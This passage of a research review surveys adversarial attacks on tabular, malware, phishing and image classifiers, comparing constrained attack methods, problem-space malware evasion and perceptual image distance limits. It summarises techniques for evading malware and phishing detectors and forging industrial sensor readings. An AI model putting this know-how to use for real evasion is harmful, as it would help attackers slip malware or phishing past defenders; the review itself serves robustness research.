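The penalties improved on plain PGD for the loan data but made no difference to feasible success on the botnet data. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the botnet result to the number of constraints. Each of the 360 relations adds a term to the loss, and the gradients of these terms often point in different or opposite directions, so their sum gives the search little useful guidance. Giving an attack all the constraints therefore doesn't ensure that it uses them well.

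### MoEvA2 searches without gradients

MoEvA2 uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate records by recombining, altering and selecting them. It needs the model's output score but not its weights. The search minimises the score for the correct class, the distance from the original record and the total penalty as separate objectives. A candidate succeeds when the score is below the decision threshold, the distance is within the budget and the penalty is zero.

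The population starts as identical copies of the original record. Simonetto and colleagues found this better than a random start because the original already satisfies every constraint. In each generation, the algorithm swaps blocks of feature values between pairs of candidates, then randomly changes some of the features the attacker controls. It ranks the enlarged population by dominance, where one candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three quantities and better on at least one. It keeps the best-ranked candidates and uses a further rule to preserve variety among them.

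A slightly infeasible candidate can survive this ranking if its score is good. The search can therefore pass through infeasible records to get from one feasible region to another, which a search that must satisfy every rule after each small step cannot do.

The loan figures also show that PGD was weak even when constraint violations were ignored. PGD could use every altered record that MoEvA2 could use, plus all the infeasible ones, yet it fooled the network on only 22.2% of loans, against 97.48% for MoEvA2. For at least three loans in four, PGD therefore missed a feasible altered record within the budget that would have fooled the network. The constraints cannot explain those misses, because PGD did not have to obey them.

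### Random forests kept some protection

Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were more resistant. MoEvA2's feasible success rate against them was 41.51% on loans, 39.30% on malware, 31.89% on phishing addresses and 5.41% on botnet traffic. An older attack that ignores constraints had a rate of 8.50% on phishing addresses and 0% on the other three.

The constraints explain little of the botnet forest's resistance. The botnet neural network had the same features and constraints, and MoEvA2 succeeded against it every time. On the forest, the attack changed the answer for only 7.62% of records, even counting infeasible results. Requiring results to satisfy the constraints made little difference on phishing either, where the rate was 32.06% without the requirement and 31.89% with it. A forest's output changes in jumps, which may give the search little guidance, so a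 better search might still find more errors.

The random forest malware detector is the strongest evidence that constraints protect a model even when the attack knows them. MoEvA2 could always fool the model or satisfy the constraints, but it did both together for only 39.30% of programs. That figure also counts only altered records within the distance budget, so some of the drop from 100% could come from that limit.

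Simonetto and colleagues then deliberately added constraints. For a pair of important features, they gave the model an extra yes-or-no feature that is true when exactly one of the two is at or above its average. An attack that moves one feature across its average must also flip the extra one. After they trained a new model with these extra features, MoEvA2's success fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan network and from 100% to 0% on the botnet network.

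This probably would not stop a real attacker. A deployed system would compute the extra feature itself, so every real application would satisfy the added rule automatically. The rule mainly hinders a search that treats the extra feature as another number to get right. It may also shrink the perturbation set, because if flipping a yes-or-no feature counts as a distance of one, any budget below one rules out the flip. The drop to zero could thus reflect an artificial restriction in feature space. A fairer test would use the original budget with an attack that changes the original features and recomputes the rest.

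### Moving linked features together

An attack can also obey constraints by changing related features as a group, as *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) does for botnet traffic. At each step, *FENCE* updates the feature with the largest gradient and the features that depend on it. Adding packets to a traffic record, for example, would also raise the total number of bytes and change the average packet size. If the new values break a constraint, the attack adjusts them until they are feasible. The 2020 attack by Sheatsley and colleagues used a simpler version of this idea, built around the transport protocol.

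This avoids the conflict among hundreds of penalty terms, but someone has to work out the families for each field. According to Simonetto and colleagues, the published implementation of *FENCE* is too specific to botnet data to reuse elsewhere.

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues examined whether C-PGD failed because it relied on gradients. They suspected instead that it failed because it used a fixed schedule of step sizes, didn't adapt to the search's progress, didn't check feasibility between steps, and started from a single point. Their replacement, CAPGD, begins with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. Each update also carries over some of the previous movement, then recomputes every feature that a formula defines.

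Across four datasets and five types of neural network, CAPGD found feasible errors for 6,597 records on which the older gradient attacks found none. C-PGD succeeded on only 132 records, and CAPGD succeeded on all of those too. On the loan data, C-PGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks. CAPGD reduced the accuracy of four of them to between 0.2% and 27.1%, but the accuracy of the fifth, STG, fell only from 66.4% to 55.5%.

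The botnet data again defeated the gradient approach, and CAPGD had no effect on any of the five networks. The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) therefore runs CAPGD first and hands the records it fails on to MoEvA2. The same constraints and the same budget now gave very different results:

| Botnet network | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under CAA |
|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 40.8% |
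| RLN | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% |

When Simonetto and colleagues then doubled the genetic search from 100 to 200 iterations, both VIME and RLN fell below 40%, and at 1,000 iterations both fell to zero. Anyone who had stopped at 100 iterations would have reported RLN as robust. Raising the permitted distance had little effect. TabTransformer and STG withstood even the long search, so the claim that protection vanishes once the attack knows the constraints does not hold in general.

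### Generating attacks with a repair layer

Iterative attacks run a new search for every record. A generative model can instead learn to produce altered records directly, which is fast after training. In *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues, 2024), the generator takes an original record and learns to produce a version that resembles real data, fools the target model, and differs little from the original.

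A constraint-repair layer at the generator's output guarantees that the final output satisfies rules that are linear inequalities. The layer goes through the features in a fixed order and makes the smallest change that satisfies the rules. If a generated customer has an average transaction of \$120 and a largest transaction of \$100, the layer either lowers the average to \$100 or raises the largest to \$120, depending on the order. The layer is differentiable, so the generator can train through it and learn how the repair will change its output. The alternative is to add the layer only after training.

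Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the constraint layer on 48 combinations of generator, dataset and target model. Adding the layer after training raised the rate of successful attacks that satisfied the constraints in 38 combinations, and training with it did so in 37. But only one generator, WGAN, had a success rate much higher than the targets' ordinary error rates. MoEvA2 was still the best attack in nine of 12 settings.

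These results cast some doubt on the claim that late repair is what makes attacks fail. On Heloc, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, WGAN fooled one network on 31% of records without the layer, 46% when trained with it, and 93% when the repair came only after training. A late repair can therefore leave an attack intact when the rules are linear and the corrections are minimal. The solver that undid PGD's results on loans had to handle non-linear relations and records with no feasible starting point nearby, so the size of the repair may matter more than its timing.

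The exact figures may be unreliable. Dyrmishi and colleagues give their distance budget as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another, and their results for C-PGD conflict with those in the Constrained Adaptive Attack paper. On phishing addresses, they report a 94% success rate for C-PGD against an RLN network, while the other paper reports that the attack lowered such a network's accuracy only from 94.4% to 92.8%. The two teams share an author but tuned their networks separately. A gap this wide suggests that implementation details can affect results more than the differences either paper set out to measure.

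### One perturbation for every record

A universal perturbation is a single set of changes that an attacker adds to any record, including ones the attacker hasn't seen. Constraints make this much harder. If an attacker adds \$500 to a loan at 1% a month over 36 months, the instalment must rise by \$16.61, but at 1.5% a month over 60 months it must rise by \$12.70, so no fixed pair of changes to the amount and the instalment fits both loans.

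Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, look for the smallest perturbation that makes the model err while keeping every constraint. Their method, the augmented Lagrangian, increases the pressure on a broken constraint until the search obeys it. For a constraint broken by an amount $v$, the search tries to reduce

$$\lambda v+\tfrac12\rho v^2,$$

where $\lambda$ and $\rho$ are weights. After each step, $\lambda$ grows by $\rho v$. With $\rho$ at 1, a violation of 0.1 that persists for ten steps adds 1 to $\lambda$. If the violation continues, the method also multiplies $\rho$ by a fixed factor at regular intervals, up to a ceiling. C-PGD gives every penalty the same weight throughout, so a few stubborn constraints can stay broken while the search improves elsewhere. Here, their weights rise and those of satisfied constraints don't.

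The attack succeeded on 2.9% of unseen loans, 58.3% of ordinary network records and 75.4% of records from medical devices when it used one perturbation for all records. ConAML, an earlier universal attack that can handle only linear constraints, succeeded on 0%, 10.3% and 35.1%. Nishad and colleagues computed these universal perturbations on records of the normal class, so on the network data the attack makes harmless traffic look malicious. That could flood a security team with false alarms, but it doesn't show that the method could hide an intrusion.

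The version that computes a separate perturbation for each record did better, with 45.2% on loans against 19.4% for MoEvA2. When Nishad and colleagues gave both attacks more iterations and made MoEvA2's population ten times larger, MoEvA2 reached 69.4% and the new method 56.6%. The network, constraints and distance budget were the same in both runs, so 50 percentage points of apparent protection against MoEvA2 came from its smaller search in the first run.

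### Constraints in physical systems

ConAML was built for industrial plants, where physics links the readings of different sensors. If a tank with a floor area of two square metres takes in 0.1 cubic metres more water a minute than it lets out, its level must rise by five centimetres a minute. An attacker who forges the level reading has to forge the flow readings to match. Some plants check such relations separately from the machine-learning model and raise an alarm when the readings violate them.

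Nishad and colleagues tested their attack on two such systems, a water treatment plant and a water distribution network, both built for research. Their method accepts any differentiable constraint, so it could include the equation for the tank, but for these plants they learned a constraint from normal readings. They looked for a weighted sum of all the sensor and actuator values that is always close to zero in normal operation. On the treatment plant, this sum averaged about 0.01 for normal readings and 0.17 for abnormal ones.

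The attack for individual records succeeded on 91.2% of readings from the treatment plant and 25.6% from the distribution network, compared with 32.8% and 1.0% for plain PGD. These results are weak evidence about physical laws. The constraint only sets an upper limit on the sum, so a forged reading that makes it strongly negative would pass. A sum over all sensors can also stay near zero when errors in two parts of the plant cancel out. An operator who checked the water balance of each tank would catch forgeries that pass this test.

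### CaFA and the phishing data

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) is the first paper discussed here to test an attack on the data behind the claim that constraints restored 34% of a model's accuracy. Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the phishing dataset to ten features, as Sheatsley and colleagues had done, and learned rules with the same loose setting of Valiant's algorithm.

CaFA begins with TabPGD, a version of PGD for tables. It scales each step to the feature's range, rounds whole numbers, and switches a category only when the gradients accumulated over many steps favour another. A second stage runs TabPGD repeatedly, each time freezing the feature that contributed least, so the final attack changes as few features as possible. A logic solver then repairs any broken rules, changing as few features as possible, and at most half of them.

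The table gives the percentage of phishing-data records that both satisfied the rules and fooled the network, before and after the solver's repair.

| Attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, rebuilt from the description by Sheatsley and colleagues | 2.8 | 32.4 |
| PGD, tuned | 3.3 | 67.1 |
| TabPGD | 54.7 | 82.5 |
| TabPGD with fewer changed features | 77.7 | 87.6 |

Sheatsley and colleagues reported 60% for their own attacks. Their code was not public, so Ben-Tov and colleagues had to rebuild it, and the resulting 32.4% may understate what the original could do. The 60% and 87.6% figures also come from different networks, and the rules differed slightly because the later study used another method to group continuous values into ranges.

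The rows of the table share the same network and rules but differ in search and budget. The budget is unlikely to explain CaFA's lead, because PGD did worse with a far looser limit. Under the paper's general settings, TabPGD could move each numerical feature by up to a thirtieth of its range, while PGD had a limit of 100. PGD's results break many rules at once and need extensive repair, whereas TabPGD leaves most features unchanged and so keeps most of the original record's consistency. CaFA repairs at the end, as the 2021 attack did, but has less to repair.

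CaFA's feasible attacks succeed on 87.6% of all test records, which leaves the network with at most 12.4% accuracy. Even if an unconstrained attack fooled it every time, the constraints could protect no more than 12.4 percentage points of accuracy. The 87.6% can include the roughly 5% of records that the network misclassifies without an attack. Most of the protection that Sheatsley and colleagues measured on the phishing data probably came from a weak search.

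### When the rules get stricter

Both studies deliberately use the setting of Valiant's algorithm that produces the loosest rules. To measure how loose these rules are, Ben-Tov and colleagues altered records in a dataset of bank customers so that they broke known rules, such as the rule that a customer the bank has never contacted before cannot have a known result from an earlier campaign. The 51,000 learned clauses caught only 7.9% of these impossible records, so satisfying them is weak evidence that an attack is feasible.

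As an alternative, they mined denial constraints, which are rules from database research that list conditions that cannot all be true at once. For example, a web page cannot have only empty links and also have 20% of its links lead to other sites. Unlike Valiant's algorithm, the mining tolerates a few exceptions in the data. The 5,000 best denial constraints caught 75.1% of the impossible bank records.

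CaFA succeeded on about 78% of bank records against sets of denial constraints that caught few violations, and on about 30% against the better set. The network and the attack were the same, so the constraints caused the difference. MoEvA2, which had defeated the loan and botnet networks almost completely, succeeded on only 8.8% of the bank records.

This supports the protective view more strongly than anything in the phishing data comparison, but it has two weaknesses. The better constraint set also rejected 11.7% of genuine bank customers, so it must exclude some changes that a real person could make. And when TabPGD ran with the solver, about 43% of its altered records still broke a rule. A better repair might have turned some of those into feasible records that the model still misclassified.

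Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to turn the computed attacks into working web pages, starting from 11 real phishing sites, and succeeded for up to about 55% of them. Adding the mined constraints gave no improvement over changing as few features as possible, because the constraints missed subtle dependencies, such as those between the shares of different kinds of links. Some repaired records satisfied every mined constraint but described pages that were impossible to build.

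## The view that only attacks on real objects count

Other researchers treat the impossible web pages that Ben-Tov and colleagues produced as decisive. They hold that a real attack must satisfy the constraints on features, but that this is not enough, because a list of numbers that satisfies them may not correspond to any working file or possible traffic. In their view, testing whether a malware detector is robust requires altering actual malware and checking that it still runs.

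A related argument is that threat models should be based on what attackers do, and that few attackers compute adversarial perturbations. The two arguments often appear together, but an attack can meet one criterion without meeting the other.

### Side-effect features

Pierazzi and colleagues write the feature mapping as $\varphi$, so a program $z$ has features $x=\varphi(z)$. An attack on an image classifier can follow the gradient back to the pixels. For software, the mapping usually can't be reversed or differentiated, so the gradient can show which feature to change but not which edit to the program would change it.

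An edit also tends to change more than the intended feature. If $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that the attacker computed in feature space and $T$ is the series of edits meant to produce it, the altered program has the features

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x+\delta^*+\eta.$$

The extra term $\eta$ contains the side-effect features, which change only because the program has to remain valid and realistic.

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of the features it finds in a program and flags the program if the total is above zero. One malicious program scores 1.0. The attacker calculates that importing a graphics library, which is common in harmless programs and has a weight of −1.5, should bring the total below zero. A clean-up tool could remove an unused import, so the attacker also adds a call to one of the library's functions, which needs a piece of text as input.

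| Feature | Weight | Planned change | Working program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports the library | −1.5 | added | added |
| Calls a function from it | +0.4 | unchanged | added |
| Contains the input text | +0.3 | unchanged | added |
| **Total, starting from 1.0** | | **−0.5** | **+0.2** |

The working program is detected even though the planned feature list evades the detector. A second malicious program with the same starting score might already contain the text. It would gain only the import and the call, so its score would end at −0.1 and it would evade the detector. The same addition can thus have different side effects in different programs, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

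Someone could write a domain constraint for this case, such as "an imported library has at least one call". But merging two pieces of software also involves renaming duplicates, declaring classes and adding resources, and Pierazzi and colleagues argue that nobody can express all of these requirements as formulas over the features. They prove that an attack on a real object can exist only if there is a feature-space attack that satisfies the constraints real objects impose. The converse also requires that the attacker can produce every permitted feature change exactly, which attackers come close to doing with images but rarely with software.

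### Four conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs a problem-space attack to state how it meets four requirements: available transformations, preserved function, plausibility and resistance to preprocessing. Two of these are hard to check. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the researchers define preserved function as passing a chosen set of tests, which makes any claim of preserved function only as reliable as the tests. Establishing plausibility often requires a study with experts.

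Earlier malware attacks failed to meet one or more of these requirements. One added entries to the file in which an Android app declares its permissions and components, but a simple check for unused permissions would find them. Another broke most of the apps it altered.

Their own attack copies working pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. To handle side effects, they first inserted each piece into a nearly empty app, recorded every feature it added, and discarded pieces that made the app look more malicious overall. The inserted code never runs, so the malicious behaviour should stay the same. They tested the attack on DREBIN, a detector that checks for features such as permissions and web addresses, and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so an attacker has to change more features. The data covered about 170,000 apps from 2017 and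 2018.

The attack evaded DREBIN and Sec-SVM with every malicious app it successfully altered, usually in under two minutes per app. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-transplanting software crashed. To check that the altered apps still worked, the researchers installed and started each one on an emulator, but they did not test everything it could do.

Hardening made Sec-SVM more robust in feature space but gave no protection against this attack. Evading the model required altering more features, which would count as a gain if the number of changes were limited. But a malware writer has no such limit, and the extra additions left most apps within the normal range of harmless ones on measures such as size.

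### Evolving files instead of feature lists

*AIMED*, by Labaca Castro, Schmitt and Dreo Rodosek, searches among the files themselves, so it doesn't need to translate features back into files. Its genetic algorithm resembles MoEvA2, but its population consists of altered Windows malware. The algorithm runs each new version in a sandbox, an isolated environment, to check that the file is not corrupt, then sends it to the detector. The two fittest versions become parents of the next generation, whose members combine their parents' changes and receive new random ones. The cycle repeats until enough versions evade detection or the search reaches its limit.

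The detector reads an actual file each time, so its output already reflects all side effects. The search needs no gradients, but the sandbox makes it slow. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) reports that files evolved against one detector also fooled others in 82% of cases. It also notes that MDEA, a similar system, does not test whether its files still work, so its successes may include broken ones. AIMED improves on this by checking that each file runs without error, but such a file may still have lost the part that does harm.

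### Starting from the attacker's situation

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to how researchers choose perturbation sets. They argue that most papers on defences against small perturbations study "toy games" with no connection to a particular security problem. In their view, anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should be able to name at least one realistic situation in which an attacker would face those rules.

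Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate cropping, a large border or a recording filmed off a television. The pirate has to preserve the content but has no reason to hide the changes, so a norm ball around the original video leaves out the attacks that pirates use.

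Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom that an attacker may have in choosing an input. Some attackers must make changes that nobody can detect, while others only have to preserve the content of a given input. Others can submit any input that looks unsuspicious, any input that carries a certain payload, or any input at all. Malware falls in the payload category because its writer can start from any program, as long as the finished one does its job, and human perception may not matter. The plausibility condition of Pierazzi and colleagues therefore needs to be justified case by case, since it matters much less when only software will inspect the file than when an analyst will.

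### What attackers do to deployed systems

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson, Pierazzi and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or computed gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company with a deep-learning detector for phishing pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found decades-old evasion techniques. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) lists blurring, cropping and misspelling, in what appears to be a summary of the same case.

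This is good evidence that crude methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample consists of pages that left the detector undecided. A well-computed attack would make the detector confidently wrong, so the page would never reach the experts. An incident database likewise contains only what somebody noticed and reported. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

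Their other cases explain why attackers might not bother. Facebook's spam filter has several layers that mix machine learning with other checks, so fooling one model is not enough to get spam posted. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that send many queries, and users learn the result late and without an explanation. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

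Most research has not focused on attacks on real objects. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at the leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% focused on images, and only three gave a cost in money.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks, drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public list of attacks on AI systems, and found that many did not involve both a malicious attacker and an unwilling victim. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malice. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* accepts some ATLAS cases as genuine evasion and observes that they tend to begin with the attacker finding a way to make unlimited queries to the model. If so, automated search may be a realistic threat even where gradient-based attacks are not.

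The largest recent body of evidence comes from *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 451,514 real phishing sites from July 2021 to July 2023 to test detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of known brands. They examined 6,000 failures by hand and identified 13 kinds of visible change that phishers had made, such as removing logos or login forms, changing colours and fonts, and closely imitating legitimate logos.

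The detector Phishpedia caught 74.5% of phishing pages for brands it knew, and 88.0% after Ji and colleagues added newer versions of the logos to its reference list. Many of its earlier misses therefore came from an outdated list and required no skill from the attacker. The researchers also altered logos themselves, using visible changes and computed perturbations, and both undermined the detectors that rely on logos. Phishers may be neglecting computed attacks because simple ones suffice, in which case a detector that stopped the simple ones could change their behaviour.

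*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on earlier evidence, citing Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients to evade detection. It adds that outsiders cannot see the gradients of a network's intrusion detector or freely query it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers might try random changes instead, but treats the gradient as a shortcut to what they could find with more attempts. This is a reasonable defence of gradient attacks if attackers can make those attempts.

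### What a failed attack on real objects proves

Defenders of feature-space attacks can reply with good reason that a problem-space attack searches only the transformations its designers thought of and managed to program. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that attacks on malware generally rely on elementary changes to the file. For Android, *REPLICANT* (2026) calls copying harmless code the most established method, and this method only adds features. If such an attack fails, the detector may still be vulnerable to one that removes or rewrites something.

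A monotonic classifier shows the problem. It can only raise its suspicion when a program gains features, so adding harmless code to malware can never help, and an attack limited to additions would report perfect robustness. Pierazzi and colleagues point out an untested alternative, which is to start from a harmless app and insert as little malicious code as possible. The classifier's guarantee does not rule this out. (The guarantee also has a price: on Windows malware, such classifiers lowered the detection rate by 13% on average and raised many false alarms.)

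The definition of robust accuracy makes the reply precise. Let $R_T(x)$ contain the features of every valid object that the programmed transformations can produce, and $R(x)$ those of every valid object that any attacker could produce. Let $S_\Omega(x)$ contain all feature lists that satisfy the domain constraints, without a limit on distance. If the constraints are true, each set lies inside the next, and

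$$A(f,S_\Omega)\;\le\;A(f,R)\;\le\;A(f,R_T).$$

The middle value is what matters in practice. A successful problem-space attack proves a real weakness, but a failed one proves little, because the transformations may be too few or the search too weak. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that a given piece of malware can have no evading variants, and a failed search doesn't reveal whether that is the case. In feature space, a successful attack may have no real counterpart, but a proof that no feasible feature list fools the model would also rule out every real attack.

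Such a proof has to cover the whole set, so an unsuccessful run of PGD is not enough. The constraints must also not exclude any real objects, but even the better set that Ben-Tov and colleagues mined for bank customers excluded some. The argument also fails if the set is limited to a norm ball, because real attackers may go outside it, as the attack on Sec-SVM did.

Testing only real objects is also difficult in practice. Ben-Tov and colleagues know of no technique that generates problem-space attacks across different fields, so each field needs its own tools. How much a feature-space test misses depends on how closely the record matches the object. A loan applicant who asks for a different amount or term produces a new valid record almost automatically, because the lender computes the instalment. In software, changing one feature can require new code whose other effects nobody knows until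 the program exists.

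## The view that human perception should set the limit

Images and sound have no counterpart to the instalment formula. Nearly any grid of pixel values is a valid picture, so rules about valid inputs exclude almost nothing. But human sight and hearing still limit an attacker who has to go unnoticed. Researchers who take this view want the perturbation set to contain exactly the changes that people would miss, and they regard the norm ball as a poor approximation of that set.

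### Where the norm ball goes wrong

Brightening every pixel of a photograph by 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, makes it slightly lighter. Adding 8 to a random half of the pixels and subtracting 8 from the rest produces grain that shows up in smooth areas such as the sky. Both changes move every pixel value by exactly 8, so the two altered images are equally far from the original under every Lp norm.

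Few people would notice if the photograph were shifted one pixel to the left, but wherever a white pixel replaced a black one, the value would change by 255, about 32 times a budget of 8. The ball therefore includes some visible changes and excludes some invisible ones.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, show visible noise on the smooth background of an image altered with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method that looks for a perturbation with a small $\ell_2$ norm. Training against norm-limited attacks can also leave a model vulnerable to other kinds of change. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained a classifier against $\ell_\infty$ attacks on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. It labelled 55.7% of the test images correctly under $\ell_\infty$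 attack, but only 4.6% under an attack that slightly bends the image.

### The perceptual threat model

Laidlaw and colleagues write $d^*(x,x')$ for how different two images look to people, and $\varepsilon^*$ for the distance at which people begin to notice. Their perceptual threat model allows the set

$$S^*(x)=\{x' : d^*(x,x')\le\varepsilon^*\},$$

where the threshold may vary from image to image. This is narrower than the unrestricted threat model, under which the attacker may submit any image that people and the model label differently. A sticker on a stop sign is plainly visible, for example, but people still recognise the sign. Laidlaw and colleagues place such patches outside the perceptual threat model for that reason. Some patches may belong inside it. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, choose the patch's location by how visible it would be there and favour changes that preserve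 colour. They report that the result also gets past several defences against patches.

Computing $d^*$ requires asking people, which is impractical for an attack that tries many candidate images for each photograph. Every practical method therefore replaces $d^*$ with a formula, and only experiments with people can show how well the formula approximates it. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists several common formulas. One of them, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the $\ell_2$ distance on another scale, so it also fails to distinguish the lighter photograph from the grainy one.

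### Colour difference

Equal steps in red, green and blue values do not look equally large. The colour space CIELAB describes each colour by its lightness $L$ and its position on two axes, $a$ from green to red and $b$ from blue to yellow. It spaces colours so that the straight-line distance

$$\Delta E=\sqrt{(\Delta L)^2+(\Delta a)^2+(\Delta b)^2}$$

roughly matches the difference people see. A later formula, CIEDE2000, compares lightness $L'$, chroma $C'$ (how vivid a colour is) and hue $H'$, and divides each difference by a scale factor:

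$$\Delta E_{00}=\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\Big)^2+R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}.$$

The last term is a correction that matters mainly for blues. The factor $S_C$ equals $1+0.045\,\bar C'$, where $\bar C'$ is the average chroma of the two colours. A chroma difference of 4 counts as 3.7 between two near-greys with an average chroma of 2, but only 0.87 between two vivid colours with an average of 80. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally can't see a colour difference below 1, but they notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance.

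*Towards Large Yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations With Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) introduces two attacks based on this formula. PerC-C&W is the Carlini–Wagner attack with the norm replaced by the CIEDE2000 colour difference, accumulated over the image. PerC-AL raises the classification loss until the image fools the model, then reduces the colour difference, and goes back to raising the loss whenever the model gets the label right again.

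With the largest search budget that Zhao and colleagues tried, C&W and PerC-C&W both succeeded every time. PerC-C&W had a larger maximum change to a pixel value (6.58 against 3.74) and a smaller accumulated colour difference (33.0 against 54.2). The smaller colour difference is expected, because PerC-C&W minimises that quantity. The larger maximum change is more informative, because it shows that the attack used changes a tight $\ell_\infty$ ball would have ruled out.

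A colour limit allows larger changes than a norm does in vivid areas of an image and smaller ones in grey areas, so neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other. The same model can therefore score higher or lower under the colour limit than under the norm.

The colour limit does not solve the problem of the shifted photograph, where black still replaces white. CIEDE2000 is also difficult to optimise. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) notes that it is nonconvex and does not correspond to a norm in any colour space, and uses the plain CIELAB distance instead to save computation.

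### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two images by their brightness, their contrast and the pattern of light and dark:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,x')=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's mean pixel value, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance of the two patches. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the division stable. Identical patches score 1.

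SSIM distinguishes between uniform brightening and random noise, even when every norm measures them as equal. On a smooth patch with a mean of 100 and a variance of 100, brightening by 8 gives an SSIM of 0.997 with the usual constants, while random noise of plus or minus 8 gives about 0.80. The same noise gives 0.99 on a heavily textured patch with a variance of 2,500.

An SSIM limit therefore also changes which perturbations are allowed, permitting small changes in overall brightness and more noise in textured areas, but less noise in smooth areas. SSIM can still give a very low score to a shifted patch that would look the same to most people. For example, if a patch consists of stripes one pixel wide, moving it by one pixel swaps light and dark, which makes the covariance negative.

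### Frequency limits

The low frequencies of an image are its gradual changes, such as the shading on a wall, and the high frequencies are its edges and fine texture. Luo and colleagues observe that people are less sensitive to changes in edges and complex textures, so their attack, SSAH, penalises changes to the low frequencies. It extracts those with a wavelet transform,

$$\phi(x)=\mathbf L^{\top}(\mathbf L\,x\,\mathbf L^{\top})\,\mathbf L,\qquad D_{\text{lf}}(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_1,$$

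where the matrix $\mathbf L$ is a low-pass filter. With the Haar wavelet that they use, $\phi$ simply replaces every block of two by two pixels with its average. Changing the four pixels by $+8$, $-8$, $-8$ and $+8$ costs nothing, because the average stays the same. Raising all four by 2 costs 8.

The penalty alone would permit a strong checkerboard pattern across a clear sky. SSAH avoids this through the other part of its loss, which pushes the network's internal representation of the perturbed image away from that of the original and towards that of the least similar image in the batch. The push ends once the representation has changed enough, so the loss does not keep enlarging the perturbation.

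The table gives Luo and colleagues' results against an undefended network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features a neural network extracts from two sets of images, and lower values mean the sets are more alike.

| Attack | Success | $\ell_2$ norm | FID | Change in low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 1.28 | 27.86 | 0.34 |
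| C&W | 100% | 0.39 | 8.23 | 0.11 |
| PerC-AL | 98.29% | 0.86 | 9.58 | 0.15 |
| SSAH without the frequency penalty | 99.96% | 0.29 | 5.73 | 0.07 |
| SSAH | 99.94% | 0.26 | 5.03 | 0.03 |

The network's accuracy is close to zero under all five attacks. SSAH's better scores mean that its perturbations are probably harder to see, but they don't measure the network's robustness. Most of the improvement over PGD was present without the frequency penalty, since FID had already fallen to 5.73. PGD keeps raising the loss after it has fooled the model and uses up its perturbation budget, whereas C&W and SSAH are designed to keep the change small. PerC-AL, which optimises colour, did slightly worse than C&W on FID, so the perceptual formulas differ on which attack is less visible.

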